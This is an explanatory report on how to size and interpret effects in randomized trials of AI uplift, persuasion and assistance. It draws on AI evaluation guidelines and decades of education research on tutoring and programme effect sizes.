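# Expected and alarming effect sizes in trials of AI uplift, persuasion and assistance

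## What do these trials measure, and in what units?

In a randomized trial of AI assistance, researchers randomly choose which participants may use an AI system, then compare how the two groups perform. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers run these trials because testing the model alone, for example on a set of exam questions, reveals little about what people achieve with its help. The main result is an effect size, which is the difference the AI makes to some outcome. Anyone who plans a trial or has to act on one needs to estimate beforehand how large the effect is likely to be and how large it would have to be to cause alarm. Decades of research on the effects of teaching programmes and the AI trials that have appeared so far can inform these estimates.

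An uplift trial measures how much access to AI improves people's performance on tasks relevant to serious misuse. In a hypothetical trial, 200 volunteers with no laboratory training attempt a harmless procedure that stands in for a dangerous one. Half of them can use an AI model as well as the internet, and 25 succeed. The other 100 have only the internet, and 5 succeed.

A persuasion trial measures how much contact with AI changes beliefs or actions. Suppose an AI system argues for a policy in chats with 1,000 adults and talks about gardening with another 1,000. Everyone then rates the policy from 0 to 100. The first group's average rating is 54 and the second's is 50, a difference of 4 points.

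An assistance trial measures how much AI improves ordinary work or learning. Suppose 300 office workers each write the same report. Those with AI take 48 minutes on average, and those without it take 60.

### The word "uplift"

Laboratories and institutes define "uplift" differently. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* says a human uplift evaluation assesses how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, the same institute likens its uplift studies to randomized trials with "representative users", such as novices. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers more broadly to any user's ability to carry out tasks, relative to a "status quo" such as internet access.

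*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of this kind, lists other uses of the word "uplift". The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access as uplift. Anthropic uses the word mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, without defining how to measure it. OpenAI seldom uses it, and has used it to mean the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, which involves no human participants.

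The meaning of uplift varies even within biology. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, call the notion "not well defined" and separate help with knowledge, such as describing a procedure, from help with the practical skill of carrying it out. They suggest that evaluators first describe the attacker they have in mind and derive the outcome from that description. The right outcome may be success within a fixed time for one attacker and the amount produced for another.

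The word "uplift" also presupposes an improvement. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the label "human uplift study" because it is common, but calls it a misnomer because some of these studies find no gain in performance. An uplift trial can also find a negative effect.

### What the lottery secures, and what the control group stands for

People who choose to use AI differ from people who do not. They may be more skilled, more motivated or under more pressure to finish, so comparing the two groups mixes those differences with the effect of the AI. Randomly assigning access to the AI makes the groups alike, on average, in every other respect, including traits nobody measured. If their results then differ by more than chance would readily produce, access is the likely cause.

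Random assignment does not make the task in a trial resemble a real attack or the volunteers resemble real attackers. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies, 15 of them randomized, with a median of 110 participants. One interviewee pointed out that researchers have to pick a few pathways to misuse, so finding no effect on one pathway does not rule out effects on the others. Researchers also usually cannot hide the treatment. A drug trial can give its control group a placebo, but people who talk with an AI system know they are doing so, and their expectations become part of the measured effect.

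The control group stands for the world without the AI system under test, and an effect size is relative to what that group has. The practitioners described controls with basic internet search, with other software, and with access to human experts. The same model would show a smaller effect when the control group has human experts than when it has a search engine. In chemical and biological safety testing, the usual control has internet access but no AI, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations. That control is getting harder to maintain because search engines now build AI into their results and participants can consult a commercial chatbot at home. If the AI helps, either kind of AI access tends to shrink the measured difference.

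A control that changes over time creates another difficulty, which one of the practitioners compared to boiling a frog. If evaluators compare each new model with whatever people already use, each difference may look modest while the absolute ability of a novice with AI rises year after year.

Offering people a treatment is also different from their receiving it. Suppose that in the invented laboratory trial only 80 of the 100 volunteers with access to the AI actually used it. The effect of the offer is still the full comparison of the two groups, 20 percentage points. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. The effect on those whom the offer led to use the AI is larger, and a simple division estimates it:

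effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

Here that is 20 ÷ 0.8, or 25 points. If 10 of the 100 controls had also secretly used a chatbot, it would be 20 ÷ 0.7, or about 29 points. The division is valid only if the offer affects people solely by changing whether they use the AI, and if it discourages nobody from using it. The guidelines recommend reporting both figures, because the effect of the offer suits decisions about wide release, where many people will ignore the tool. A determined attacker would not ignore it, so the effect of use is often the better guide to misuse. The effect of use still depends on participants' skill with AI at the time of the trial. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete newcomer to AI might show little benefit now but succeed after six months of practice.

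### Four ways to state one result

Many outcomes are a matter of success or failure. Write p₁ for the success rate with AI and p₀ for the rate without it, both as fractions between 0 and 1. Then:

- difference in percentage points = 100 × (p₁ − p₀)
- risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀
- odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

In medical usage, "risk" means the probability of an event, whether or not the event is welcome. Odds are the number who succeed divided by the number who fail, so a success rate of 80% corresponds to odds of 4. In persuasion trials, "percentage point" can also mean one unit on an opinion scale from 0 to 100, which is the sense in which the invented chatbot moved opinion by 4 points.

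For outcomes with many possible values, such as test scores, minutes or ratings, researchers often use the standardized effect, which has the standard deviation (SD) as its unit:

standardized effect = (mean with AI − mean without AI) ÷ standard deviation of the outcome

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individuals' results vary around their average. If the standard deviation is 25 points for the policy ratings, the chatbot's effect is 4 ÷ 25, or 0.16 SD. If it is 20 minutes for the report, the office workers' saving of 12 minutes is 0.6 SD, with the sign reversed because less time is better. Work studies often report such a saving as a percentage of average time, which here is a 20% cut.

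A success rate can be put on the SD scale too. The conversion assumes that success means passing a cut-off on some hidden scale of performance, and that performance on this scale follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose standard deviation is π/√3, about 1.81. The natural logarithm of the odds ratio is then the distance the AI shifts the curve, and dividing by 1.81 expresses that distance in standard deviations:

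standardized effect = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

The choice of unit can change the whole impression of a result, as these invented rises show.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Percentage points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 SD |
| 60% | 80% | 20 | 1.33 | 2.7 | 0.54 SD |
| 1% | 3% | 2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.62 SD |
| 58% | 60% | 2 | 1.03 | 1.1 | 0.05 SD |
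| 5% | 7% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.20 SD |

A rise from 5% to 25% and a rise from 60% to 80% are both 20 points, but AI multiplies the success rate by 5 in the first case and by about 1.33 in the second. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, uses 2-point rises from 1% and from 58% to warn that a difference means little without the underlying rate. Ratios have the same weakness: a fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 4% to 3% both have a risk ratio of 0.75.

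Risk ratios also have a ceiling. When 66% of the control group succeeds, even perfect success with AI gives a ratio of only about 1.5. Easy tasks are therefore a poor choice for an uplift trial, so Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish.

Odds ratios invite a different mistake. Readers often take them for risk ratios, which overstates the effect when success is common. The odds ratio of 2.7 in the second row does not mean that people with AI were 2.7 times as likely to succeed; they were 1.33 times as likely. Rücker, in *converting Odds Ratio to Risk Ratio in CHE model*, a mailing-list post by a medical statistician, gives the formula for moving between the two:

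risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ [1 + (odds ratio − 1) × p₀]

Given the base rate, one can convert a standardized effect into a change in success rate. An effect of 0.2 SD corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.44, which would raise success from 5% to about 7% (a risk ratio of 1.41) or from 60% to about 68%.

The standardized effect depends on who took part, so it can't always be compared across trials. A gain of 3 marks is 0.2 SD in a mixed class whose marks have a standard deviation of 15, and 0.3 SD in a selected class where the standard deviation is 10, though the teaching may have worked equally well in both. The psychologist Jacob Cohen labeled certain values of the standardized effect "small" or "large", but these labels don't correct for this difference.

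### Chance, and what evaluators believed before the trial

Any trial gives only an estimate, because randomly assigning the same volunteers again would have produced a somewhat different result. A confidence interval shows how imprecise the estimate is. In the invented laboratory trial, with 25 and 5 successes in groups of 100, the estimate is 20 points and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 30 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and the assumptions of the analysis held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between 10 and 30 points. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, though many still overstate how certain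 an interval is.

A significance test starts from the assumption that the AI has no effect. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if this and all the analysis's other assumptions were true. Researchers customarily call a result statistically significant when P is 0.05 or less. The AI trial guidelines recommend a stricter cut-off of 0.005 for novel claims because early studies in a young field set precedents.

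If the laboratory trial had only 20 volunteers per group, with 5 successes against 1, the estimate would still be 20 points, but the interval would run from about −1 to 41 and P would be about 0.07. An evaluator who reported "no uplift" would be misreading the result, since a rise of 40 points is as compatible with the data as no rise. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this error among 25 common misinterpretations. The error is dangerous in safety work because a small trial can make a hazardous model look harmless.

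Power is the probability that a trial will produce a significant result if the true effect has a stated size. Researchers often aim for 80%. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two trials of the same real effect each have 80% power, there is a 64% chance that both reach significance and a 32% chance that only one does. When only one does, readers may see a conflict where none exists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports make clear what an uplift experiment did and did not have the power to show.

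None of these quantities gives the probability that the effect exceeds some worrying size. To calculate that, an evaluator also needs a prior, a probability distribution for the effect set before anyone sees the trial's data. A simple prior might assign a probability of about two-thirds to an effect between 0 and 0.4 SD and spread the rest thinly on either side. Combining the prior with the trial's estimate gives an updated distribution, which shows the probability that the effect is above any chosen value, though this probability is only as reliable as the evidence behind the prior. *The BASIE (BAyeSian Interpretation of Estimates) Framework* (Deke, Finucane and Thal, 2022), written for the US Department of Education, sets out the steps for education researchers as an alternative to significance testing. *Moving Beyond Statistical Significance*, from the research firm Mathematica, describes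 the aim as calculating the probability that a programme has meaningful effects, in light of earlier evidence.

### Why an evaluator needs an expected size in advance

The number of participants a trial needs depends on the expected effect size, since small effects take far more people to detect than large ones. A team that expects 1.0 SD and recruits accordingly will probably miss a true effect of 0.2 SD. Where a field has no benchmarks, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises planning for 0.3 to 0.4 SD. It also lists the lack of benchmarks as a threat to sound conclusions, giving the example of a study that reports 0.3 SD with no basis for judging whether that is large enough to matter.

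Knowing what effect size to expect also helps in judging a surprising result. Suppose a trial with 20 people per group reports an effect of 1.0 SD. If comparable trials have usually found 0.2 SD, luck probably accounts for much of the estimate, and the trial is worth repeating before anyone draws large conclusions. If comparable trials have often found 0.8 SD, the new result is unremarkable.

The remaining reason is that AI companies have committed to extra safeguards when models cross certain risk thresholds. According to the guidelines, many capability thresholds refer loosely to increasing human capabilities, without stating whether the people in the comparison already have AI. A usable threshold has to specify the task, the participants, the control group and the unit. One rule might call for action when AI at least doubles the success rate, another when it adds at least 10 percentage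 points. A rise from 1% to 3% triggers only the doubling rule, and a rise from 60% to 80% triggers only the 10-point rule. Choosing between the rules means deciding which of those rises is more dangerous. If evaluators decide after seeing the results, they can pick whichever rule gives the answer they prefer.

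## How large are effects in education when they are measured well?

Education researchers have run randomized trials for about a century, including hundreds of large ones since the early 2000s. The outcome is usually a test score, so most results can be expressed in standard deviations (SD). In the better trials, the typical programme raises scores by 0.10 SD or less. Researchers long expected much larger effects because their idea of a normal effect came from outside education.

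### Cohen's small, medium and large

Jacob Cohen proposed calling a standardized effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Few researchers had an expected effect size to use when planning a study, and these values gave them one. According to Replication Index, a blog on research methods, Cohen took 2,088 statistical tests from 70 articles in a psychology journal and calculated the power each would have had to detect a small, a medium and a large effect. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) reports that average power against a medium effect was 0.48, so the tests had, on average, about an even chance of detecting one.

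Cohen meant a medium effect to be one "visible to the naked eye of a careful observer". He set the small value noticeably below medium but above trivial, and the large value as far above medium as small is below it. He illustrated the scale with the heights of girls: the average difference between 15- and 16-year-olds is about 0.2 SD, and between 13- and 18-year-olds about 0.8 SD. He said he made the definitions "subjectively". Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, instead traces them to a handful of small laboratory experiments in social psychology, mostly on undergraduates. On either account, the values were not derived from trials in schools. Cohen's handbook advised using them only when there was no better basis for an estimate.

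The effect size a researcher assumes determines how many participants the trial recruits. For 80% power at the usual significance level, Cohen gives 26 people per group for an effect of 0.8 SD, 64 for 0.5 and 393 for 0.2. The same formula gives about 1,570 per group for 0.10 SD. A researcher who assumes a medium effect of 0.5 SD when the true effect is 0.10 SD, which is typical in education, therefore recruits about a twenty-fifth of the people the trial needs.

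### Yearly growth, gaps between groups and earlier results

Hill, Bloom and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research*, proposed judging an effect against evidence about the same kind of pupils, programme and test, and worked out three such comparisons.

One comparison is with normal yearly growth, calculated from the national samples that publishers of seven reading tests and six maths tests use to set their norms. Subtracting each grade's average score from the next grade's and dividing by the standard deviation (SD) gives a year's progress in SD. American pupils are about six years old in grade 1 and about seventeen in grade 12.

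| Spring to spring | Reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten to grade 1 | 1.52 SD | 1.14 SD |
| Grade 1 to 2 | 0.97 SD | 1.03 SD |
| Grade 3 to 4 | 0.36 SD | 0.52 SD |
| Grade 5 to 6 | 0.32 SD | 0.41 SD |
| Grade 8 to 9 | 0.24 SD | 0.22 SD |
| Grade 11 to 12 | 0.06 SD | 0.01 SD |

An effect of 0.10 SD in reading is a tenth of a year's growth between grades 1 and 2, nearly a third between grades 5 and 6, and more than a full year's growth in the last year of school. Claims that a programme added some number of "months of learning" come from dividing its effect by a year's growth, so they share the problems of the growth figures. Young children's scores rise quickly with or without a programme, because yearly growth includes growing up and everything learned at home. The figures for the oldest pupils are uncertain, partly because weaker students have dropped out and partly because the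 tests may no longer match what schools teach.

A second way to judge an effect is to compare it with gaps that policymakers want to close. In fourth-grade reading, Black pupils scored 0.83 SD below white pupils on average, and pupils eligible for free or reduced-price lunches scored 0.74 SD below the rest. Boys trailed girls by 0.18 SD. Hill and colleagues also compared weak schools (at the 10th percentile of their district) with average ones in four urban districts, after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds and earlier scores. Those gaps ranged from 0.07 to 0.43 SD, depending on the district, grade and subject. A gain of 0.10 SD is therefore small relative to the gap between Black and white pupils but substantial relative to many of the gaps between schools. In an uplift trial, the comparable gap would be the one between novices and experts.

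Comparisons with students' growth and with achievement gaps help a reader judge whether an effect matters, but the results of similar programmes are a better guide to how large an effect the next trial is likely to find. Hill and colleagues collected 468 effects from 61 randomized studies published since 1995. The average was 0.33 SD in elementary schools, 0.51 SD in middle schools and 0.27 SD in high schools. These averages are roughly between Cohen's benchmarks for small and medium effects, but the elementary-school results varied widely by type of test. The average was 0.44 SD on tests that researchers had made for the intervention or its topic, 0.23 SD on standardized tests of a narrow skill, such as vocabulary, and 0.07 SD on broad standardized tests. Only 21 effects came from broad tests, and the programmes also differed between the three groups, so the type of test may not explain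 all of the sixfold difference. Larger collections have shown the same pattern, however.

### Kraft's distribution

Kraft, an education economist, collected 1,942 effects on standardized test scores from 747 randomized trials of programmes for pupils from preschool to grade 12. The median effect was 0.10 SD. One effect in four was zero or negative, and one in ten was above 0.47 SD. Cohen's "small" effect of 0.2 SD would exceed more than two-thirds of these effects, and his "medium" effect of 0.5 SD would exceed more than nine-tenths.

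The average, 0.16 SD, is higher than the median because a few trials reported very large effects. These large effects came disproportionately from small trials. When Kraft weighted each effect by the number of pupils in the trial, the average fell to 0.04 SD.

| Trials | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.08 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.47 SD |
| Up to 100 pupils | −0.10 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.77 SD |
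| 101 to 250 pupils | −0.14 SD | 0.12 SD | 0.49 SD |
| 251 to 500 pupils | −0.07 SD | 0.15 SD | 0.40 SD |
| 501 to 2,000 pupils | −0.05 SD | 0.09 SD | 0.27 SD |
| More than 2,000 pupils | −0.06 SD | 0.03 SD | 0.17 SD |
| Broad tests | −0.08 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.43 SD |
| Narrow tests | −0.12 SD | 0.17 SD | 0.70 SD |
| Funded by the US Department of Education | −0.14 SD | 0.03 SD | 0.23 SD |

The median effect in trials with up to 100 pupils was eight times the median in trials with more than 2,000. Kraft attributes some of this difference to publication bias and some to the expense of testing intensive programmes on many pupils. The last row, perhaps the most informative, shows a median effect of 0.03 SD in 49 trials funded by the US Department of Education. The department requires the researchers it funds to register their design in advance and report what they find, so disappointing results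 are less likely to go unreported.

Subject and age mattered less than one might expect. The median effect was 0.07 SD for maths and 0.12 SD for reading, and the difference came entirely from tests of early literacy up to third grade. From fourth grade on, the median effects for reading were between 0.04 and 0.08 SD, similar to those for maths.

Kraft proposed calling an effect below 0.05 SD small, one from 0.05 to just under 0.20 SD medium, and one of 0.20 SD or more large. These cutoffs split the distribution roughly into thirds. He defends calling 0.20 SD large by comparing it with the effect of a year of school. By fifth grade, pupils gain 0.40 SD or less over a school year, and schools account for only about 40% of that gain, with the rest coming from home and from growing older. A year of school therefore adds about 0.16 SD, and it takes more than 1,000 hours and costs more than $10,000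 per pupil.

Kraft's cutoffs for effect sizes are meant to vary with the type of trial. For early literacy, he suggests raising them to 0.10 and 0.30 SD. For a big preregistered trial with a broad test, he would call 0.15 or even 0.10 SD large. An evaluator who uses an education result as a benchmark needs one from a similar type of trial, because "the usual effect in education" could mean 0.24 SD or 0.03 SD.

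### What an effect costs, and whether it would spread

Effect-size bands don't account for cost, so Kraft pairs each effect with its cost per pupil in 2016 dollars, classed as low (under $500), moderate ($500 to just under $4,000) or high ($4,000 or more). The three effect bands and three cost bands form a grid of nine cells, and cells along the same diagonal offer roughly similar value for money. The cost cutoffs are rough because they are based on only 68 programmes.

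His main example compares free breakfasts for all pupils with daily individual tutoring. The breakfasts raised maths scores by 0.09 SD and cost between $50 and $200 per pupil a year. The tutoring raised them by 0.23 SD and cost more than $2,500. Even at the top of its price range, breakfast yields about 0.45 SD per $1,000, against at most 0.09 SD for tutoring. (A school cannot actually buy 0.45 SD by serving breakfast five times over, so the ratio ranks uses of a small budget better than it predicts what a large one would achieve.)

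The last step is to rate the programme as easy, reasonable or hard to scale, based on whether its effect would survive if many more schools adopted it. These ratings have no data-based cutoffs, so the reader has to judge whether the programme would suit a wide range of pupils, whether ordinary staff would carry it out properly and whether anyone would block it. The breakfast programme is easy to scale because canteens already have the equipment and the work takes little training. Tutoring is reasonable, though schools must rearrange the day and find good tutors. Kraft is more doubtful about a scheme that paid teachers a bonus in advance and took it back if their pupils failed to improve. It raised maths scores by 0.22 SD for $40 to $200 per pupil, which puts it in the best cell of the grid. But teachers' unions would probably fight it, and other teachers might not respond as strongly.

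### Large trials, poorer countries and the rate of failure

When a collection of studies is drawn from many sources, it is unclear how much selective publication has shaped it. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) instead covers 141 trials commissioned by two funders, the Education Endowment Foundation in England and the National Center for Education Evaluation in the United States. The trials included 1,222,024 pupils, and the mean effect was 0.06 SD.

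The confidence intervals averaged 0.30 SD in width. Around the mean effect, an interval that wide runs from −0.09 to 0.21 SD, so a typical trial could not distinguish a mildly harmful programme from one whose effect Kraft would call large. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effective programme with how well they fit an ineffective one. A value of 1 favours neither, and the median of 0.56 weakly favours no effect. The large total enrolment did not narrow the intervals much because these trials generally assign whole schools or classes, and pupils in the same school resemble one another.

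Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, added the English foundation's trials published up to 2025 and found intervals about as wide as in the earlier trials. They put the average cost of a trial at around £500,000. When they compared the intervals with Kraft's distribution for broad tests, a median result was statistically indistinguishable from anything between the 10th and the 70th percentile (−0.08 to 0.20 SD), so league tables of programmes by effect size mostly reflect noise.

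Effects are similar in poorer countries, although schools there often lack basic materials and a programme might have more room to help. In *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*, Evans and Yuan (2022) gathered 234 studies from 51 low- and middle-income countries, 96 of which were randomized trials that measured reading or maths. The median effect on learning was 0.10 SD and the 90th percentile was 0.45 SD, almost exactly Kraft's figures. The median effect on getting children into school and keeping them there was slightly smaller, at 0.07 SD.

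Larger studies found smaller effects there as well, with a median effect on learning of 0.23 SD in the smallest quarter of studies (up to 732 pupils) and 0.06 SD in the largest quarter (more than 4,974). Evans and Yuan checked for publication bias by comparing journal articles, which had a median effect of 0.09 SD, with working papers and reports, which had a median of 0.11 SD. This is weak evidence against publication bias, since a researcher with a null result may never write even a working paper. Their other explanation for the smaller effects in larger studies is that a pilot is easier to run well than a national programme.

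Kraft later repeated the exercise with more data. According to a summary by EdCentral, an education research site, the new collection had 3,426 effects from 973 studies, and the median was again 0.10 SD. In *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, Kraft (2023) points out that 36% of the effects were below 0.05 SD, and he is sure that publication bias hides many more failures. The 36% is a share of estimates, so it includes some good programmes that scored low by chance and leaves out some useless ones that scored high. As a rough base rate, though, it means that anyone planning a trial in education should expect at least a one-in-three chance of finding little or no effect.

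### Can any benchmark be fixed?

Some methodologists reject such benchmarks altogether. Glass, McGaw and Smith wrote in 1981 that there was "no wisdom whatsoever" in attaching labels to effect sizes, a passage Kraft quotes. Hill and colleagues also concluded that no single rule of thumb can fit every case. They reason that a standardized effect reflects the trial's design as well as the programme. For example, the tutoring effect for pupils who received the tutoring is 0.23 SD when measured against the spread of scores in the control group, but 0.19 SD when measured against the wider spread across the country. For all pupils offered tutoring, whether or not they took it up, it is 0.13 SD. The first figure is large on Kraft's bands and the other two are medium.

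*The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this objection. It examined 197 studies of early reading in low- and middle-income countries, many of which measured how many words a child reads aloud in a minute. One extra word per minute equalled 0.03 SD in one study and 0.55 SD in another, so the standard deviation must have been about 33 words a minute in the first and about 2 in the second. Standard deviations that small tend to occur where many children in the control group cannot read a single word and so score zero. A tiny gain then becomes a very large standardized effect. Uplift trials that score progress through a difficult laboratory task run the same risk if most of the control group completes almost none of it.

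Converting raw gains to standard deviations also changed which programmes appeared most effective, and only 23% of the papers gave both figures. One of the critics, Evans, compiled the 2022 collection with Yuan, and so has built and used such benchmarks. Rossiter and colleagues would keep standardized effects, but ask researchers to also report the raw gain and the distribution of scores used to calculate the standard deviation.

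Kraft's bands have another weakness, in the results they are based on. A trial of two maths curricula can report the same finding as +0.17 or −0.17 SD, depending on which curriculum counts as the treatment. Ignoring the sign would raise both of Kraft's lines, and leaving out results that are indistinguishable from zero would raise them further. These changes might suit someone who wants to know how large an effect is when there is one, but they would mislead someone forecasting a trial, because the new programme may have no effect.

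Kraft answers the wider objection on practical grounds. People judge magnitudes by comparison, and decades of warnings have not stopped them from using Cohen's values, so he thinks only a simple replacement will. He limits his bands to randomized or similarly rigorous studies with standardized tests, and describes them as a starting point to adjust for the features of each trial. In the 2023 article he adds that the dispute over labels distracts from how often interventions fail, which is clear wherever one draws the lines between bands.

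The answer is convincing for forecasting. Anyone planning a trial has to assume an effect size, and the results of several hundred comparable trials are a better guide than Cohen's judgement of what an observer would notice. The answer is much less convincing as a defence of ranking programmes or calling an effect important, because the differences in tests and samples that Rossiter and colleagues document can outweigh the differences between programmes.

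Sims and colleagues recommend giving up comparability in most trials and using narrower tests that match what the programme teaches. They argue that effects on broad tests, which are meant to make programmes comparable, are too small and the intervals too wide for a useful comparison. Narrower tests usually produce larger effects and so give a trial more power. In one trial with a narrow test, 54 maths classes spent four months on worksheets that either mixed different types of problem or grouped them by type. On a later test, written by the researchers to cover exactly that material, pupils with mixed worksheets scored 0.83 SD higher. This is good evidence that mixing helps pupils retain what they practised, but it gives no reason to expect an effect near 0.83 SD on a national maths exam.

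## Why did education's early effects come out large and shrink as programmes grew?

In 1984 a famous paper reported that tutoring had an effect of 2 SD. Forty years later, when school districts tutored thousands of pupils, evaluators mostly found effects of less than 0.10 SD. Part of that fall comes from a change in how researchers measured the effect. The rest is a real loss of effectiveness, because large programmes gave pupils less tutoring and often had trouble running it.

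### Bloom's two sigmas

The figure of 2 SD comes from the dissertations of two doctoral students at the University of Chicago, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Their supervisor made it famous: Bloom (1984), in *The 2 Sigma Problem*, presented tutoring as the best form of teaching anyone had devised and asked how schools could match it at a lower cost. (Sigma is the Greek letter statisticians use for the standard deviation.)

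Anania and Burke randomly assigned pupils in grades 4, 5 and 8 to ordinary lessons in classes of about 30, to "mastery learning" or to tutoring. Mastery learning added short tests to the same lessons, followed by help with whatever a pupil had got wrong and a second test. Tutored pupils went through the same cycle of tests and corrections, either alone with a tutor or in groups of two or three. The teaching lasted 11 periods over three weeks and covered either probability or map-making. On the final test, the average tutored pupil scored about 2 SD above the average for ordinary lessons, higher than 98% of that group. Mastery learning raised the average score by about 1 SD.

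Bloom's tutoring paper had enormous influence on educational technology, according to No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading*. In 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, promoted an AI tutor in a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

The policy researcher Paul von Hippel re-examined the dissertations in 2024 for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*. He found that the experiments were small and well designed, and that the effect was real but depended on much more than tutoring. Anania and Burke had deliberately chosen topics the pupils had never studied and tested them only on those topics, and a large effect is easier to produce when everyone starts with no knowledge of the material.

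The extra tests mattered at least as much. Tutored pupils who scored below 80% on a quiz in Anania's experiment, or below 90% in Burke's, got corrections and took another quiz. Anania's tutored pupils scored 11 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first in week one, 20 points in week two and 30 in week three, although Bloom wrote that tutored pupils needed very little correction. In Burke's experiment the corrections also gave tutored pupils about an hour more teaching a week than pupils in ordinary lessons. By von Hippel's calculation, the mastery-learning pupils, who had the quizzes but no tutors, finished 1.1 SD above the ordinary classes. That leaves about 0.9 SD for the tutoring, if the two effects add together.

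The tutors had also trained in giving feedback and asking leading questions, and tutoring replaced lessons entirely. A school that hired tutors for an hour after class would have reproduced little of this. Bloom took other effect sizes from a summary by Herbert Walberg, which put tutoring at 0.40 SD. Bloom kept that number in his table but relabelled it as the effect of remedial tutoring by other pupils.

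### From 0.4 SD to 0.16 SD

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into a weighted average. Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik had published one in 1982, before Bloom wrote, that covered 65 tutoring studies and found an average effect of 0.33 SD. Only one of those studies, with 32 pupils, had reached 2 SD. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) covered 96 studies and found an average of 0.37 SD, and none reached 2 SD. Other teams also found effects of 0.3 to 0.4 SD, roughly what an American pupil gains in reading over a year of upper elementary school.

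These averages were very influential after the pandemic closed schools. By one estimate, American states and districts spent more than $3 billion of federal aid on tutoring. But most of the trials behind the averages had tested small programmes, and a district planning to tutor thousands of pupils needed to know what a large one would achieve.

Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) reviewed 265 randomized trials in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, about three times as many as any earlier review. In 59% of the trials, the tutored group had fewer than 100 pupils. The average effect across all trials was 0.42 SD, with a prediction interval from −0.31 to 1.16 SD, the range where the effect of one more programme would probably fall. The researchers then sorted the trials by the number of pupils assigned to tutoring. They also calculated averages for the American trials that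 used standardized tests, which were closest to what American officials were planning.

| Pupils assigned to tutoring | Number of trials | Average effect, all trials | Average effect, US trials with standardized tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 157 | 0.55 SD | 0.44 SD |
| 100 to 399 | 79 | 0.32 SD | 0.30 SD |
| 400 to 999 | 20 | 0.25 SD | 0.21 SD |
| 1,000 or more | 9 | 0.14 SD | 0.16 SD |
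| Any number | 265 | 0.42 SD | 0.35 SD |

The two figures for large American programmes, 0.21 and 0.16 SD, are between a third and a half of the overall average. They differ a good deal in reliability. For programmes of 400 to 999 pupils, the prediction interval runs from 0.06 to 0.37 SD, so a new programme of that size would probably do at least some good. The 0.16 SD has a standard error of 0.154, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.46 SD. The trials show clearly that effects fall as programmes grow to several hundred pupils, but they leave the effect beyond 1,000 pupils very uncertain. (These numbers come from the working paper of October 2024; the journal version appeared in *Review of Educational Research* in June 2026.)

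Average effects have also fallen over time, from 0.58 SD in trials published between 2000 and 2009 to 0.38 SD in the following decade and 0.27 SD from 2020 on. Differences between decades remained after Kraft, Schueler and Falken adjusted for the features of the trials and programmes. Stricter research methods are a plausible reason, though the review could not separate their effect from that of changes in school policy.

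### Tutoring whole districts

Nashville's public schools began a tutoring programme with a pilot for 132 pupils in spring 2021 and had tutored more than 6,800 two years later. In *The Scaling Dynamics and Causal Effects of a District-Operated Tutoring Program*, Kraft, Edwards and Cannata (2024) randomly assigned pupils to the pilot and, for the first expansion, randomly assigned 68 schools to start either in autumn 2021 or later. For the full two years, they compared the progress of tutored pupils with that of untutored pupils in the same schools and grades. Reading scores rose by 0.04 to 0.09 SD. Maths scores did not rise on average, nor did course grades in either subject.

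The What Works Clearinghouse (2026), the US government's service for rating education research, accepted the randomized evidence "with reservations". Many pupils were missing from the final data, although those who remained in the two groups had been similar at the start. Kraft, one of the academics who had lobbied the federal government for mass tutoring, told Chalkbeat that researchers needed to "recalibrate" their expectations (*Nashville students aren't benefiting much from tutoring, new study shows*).

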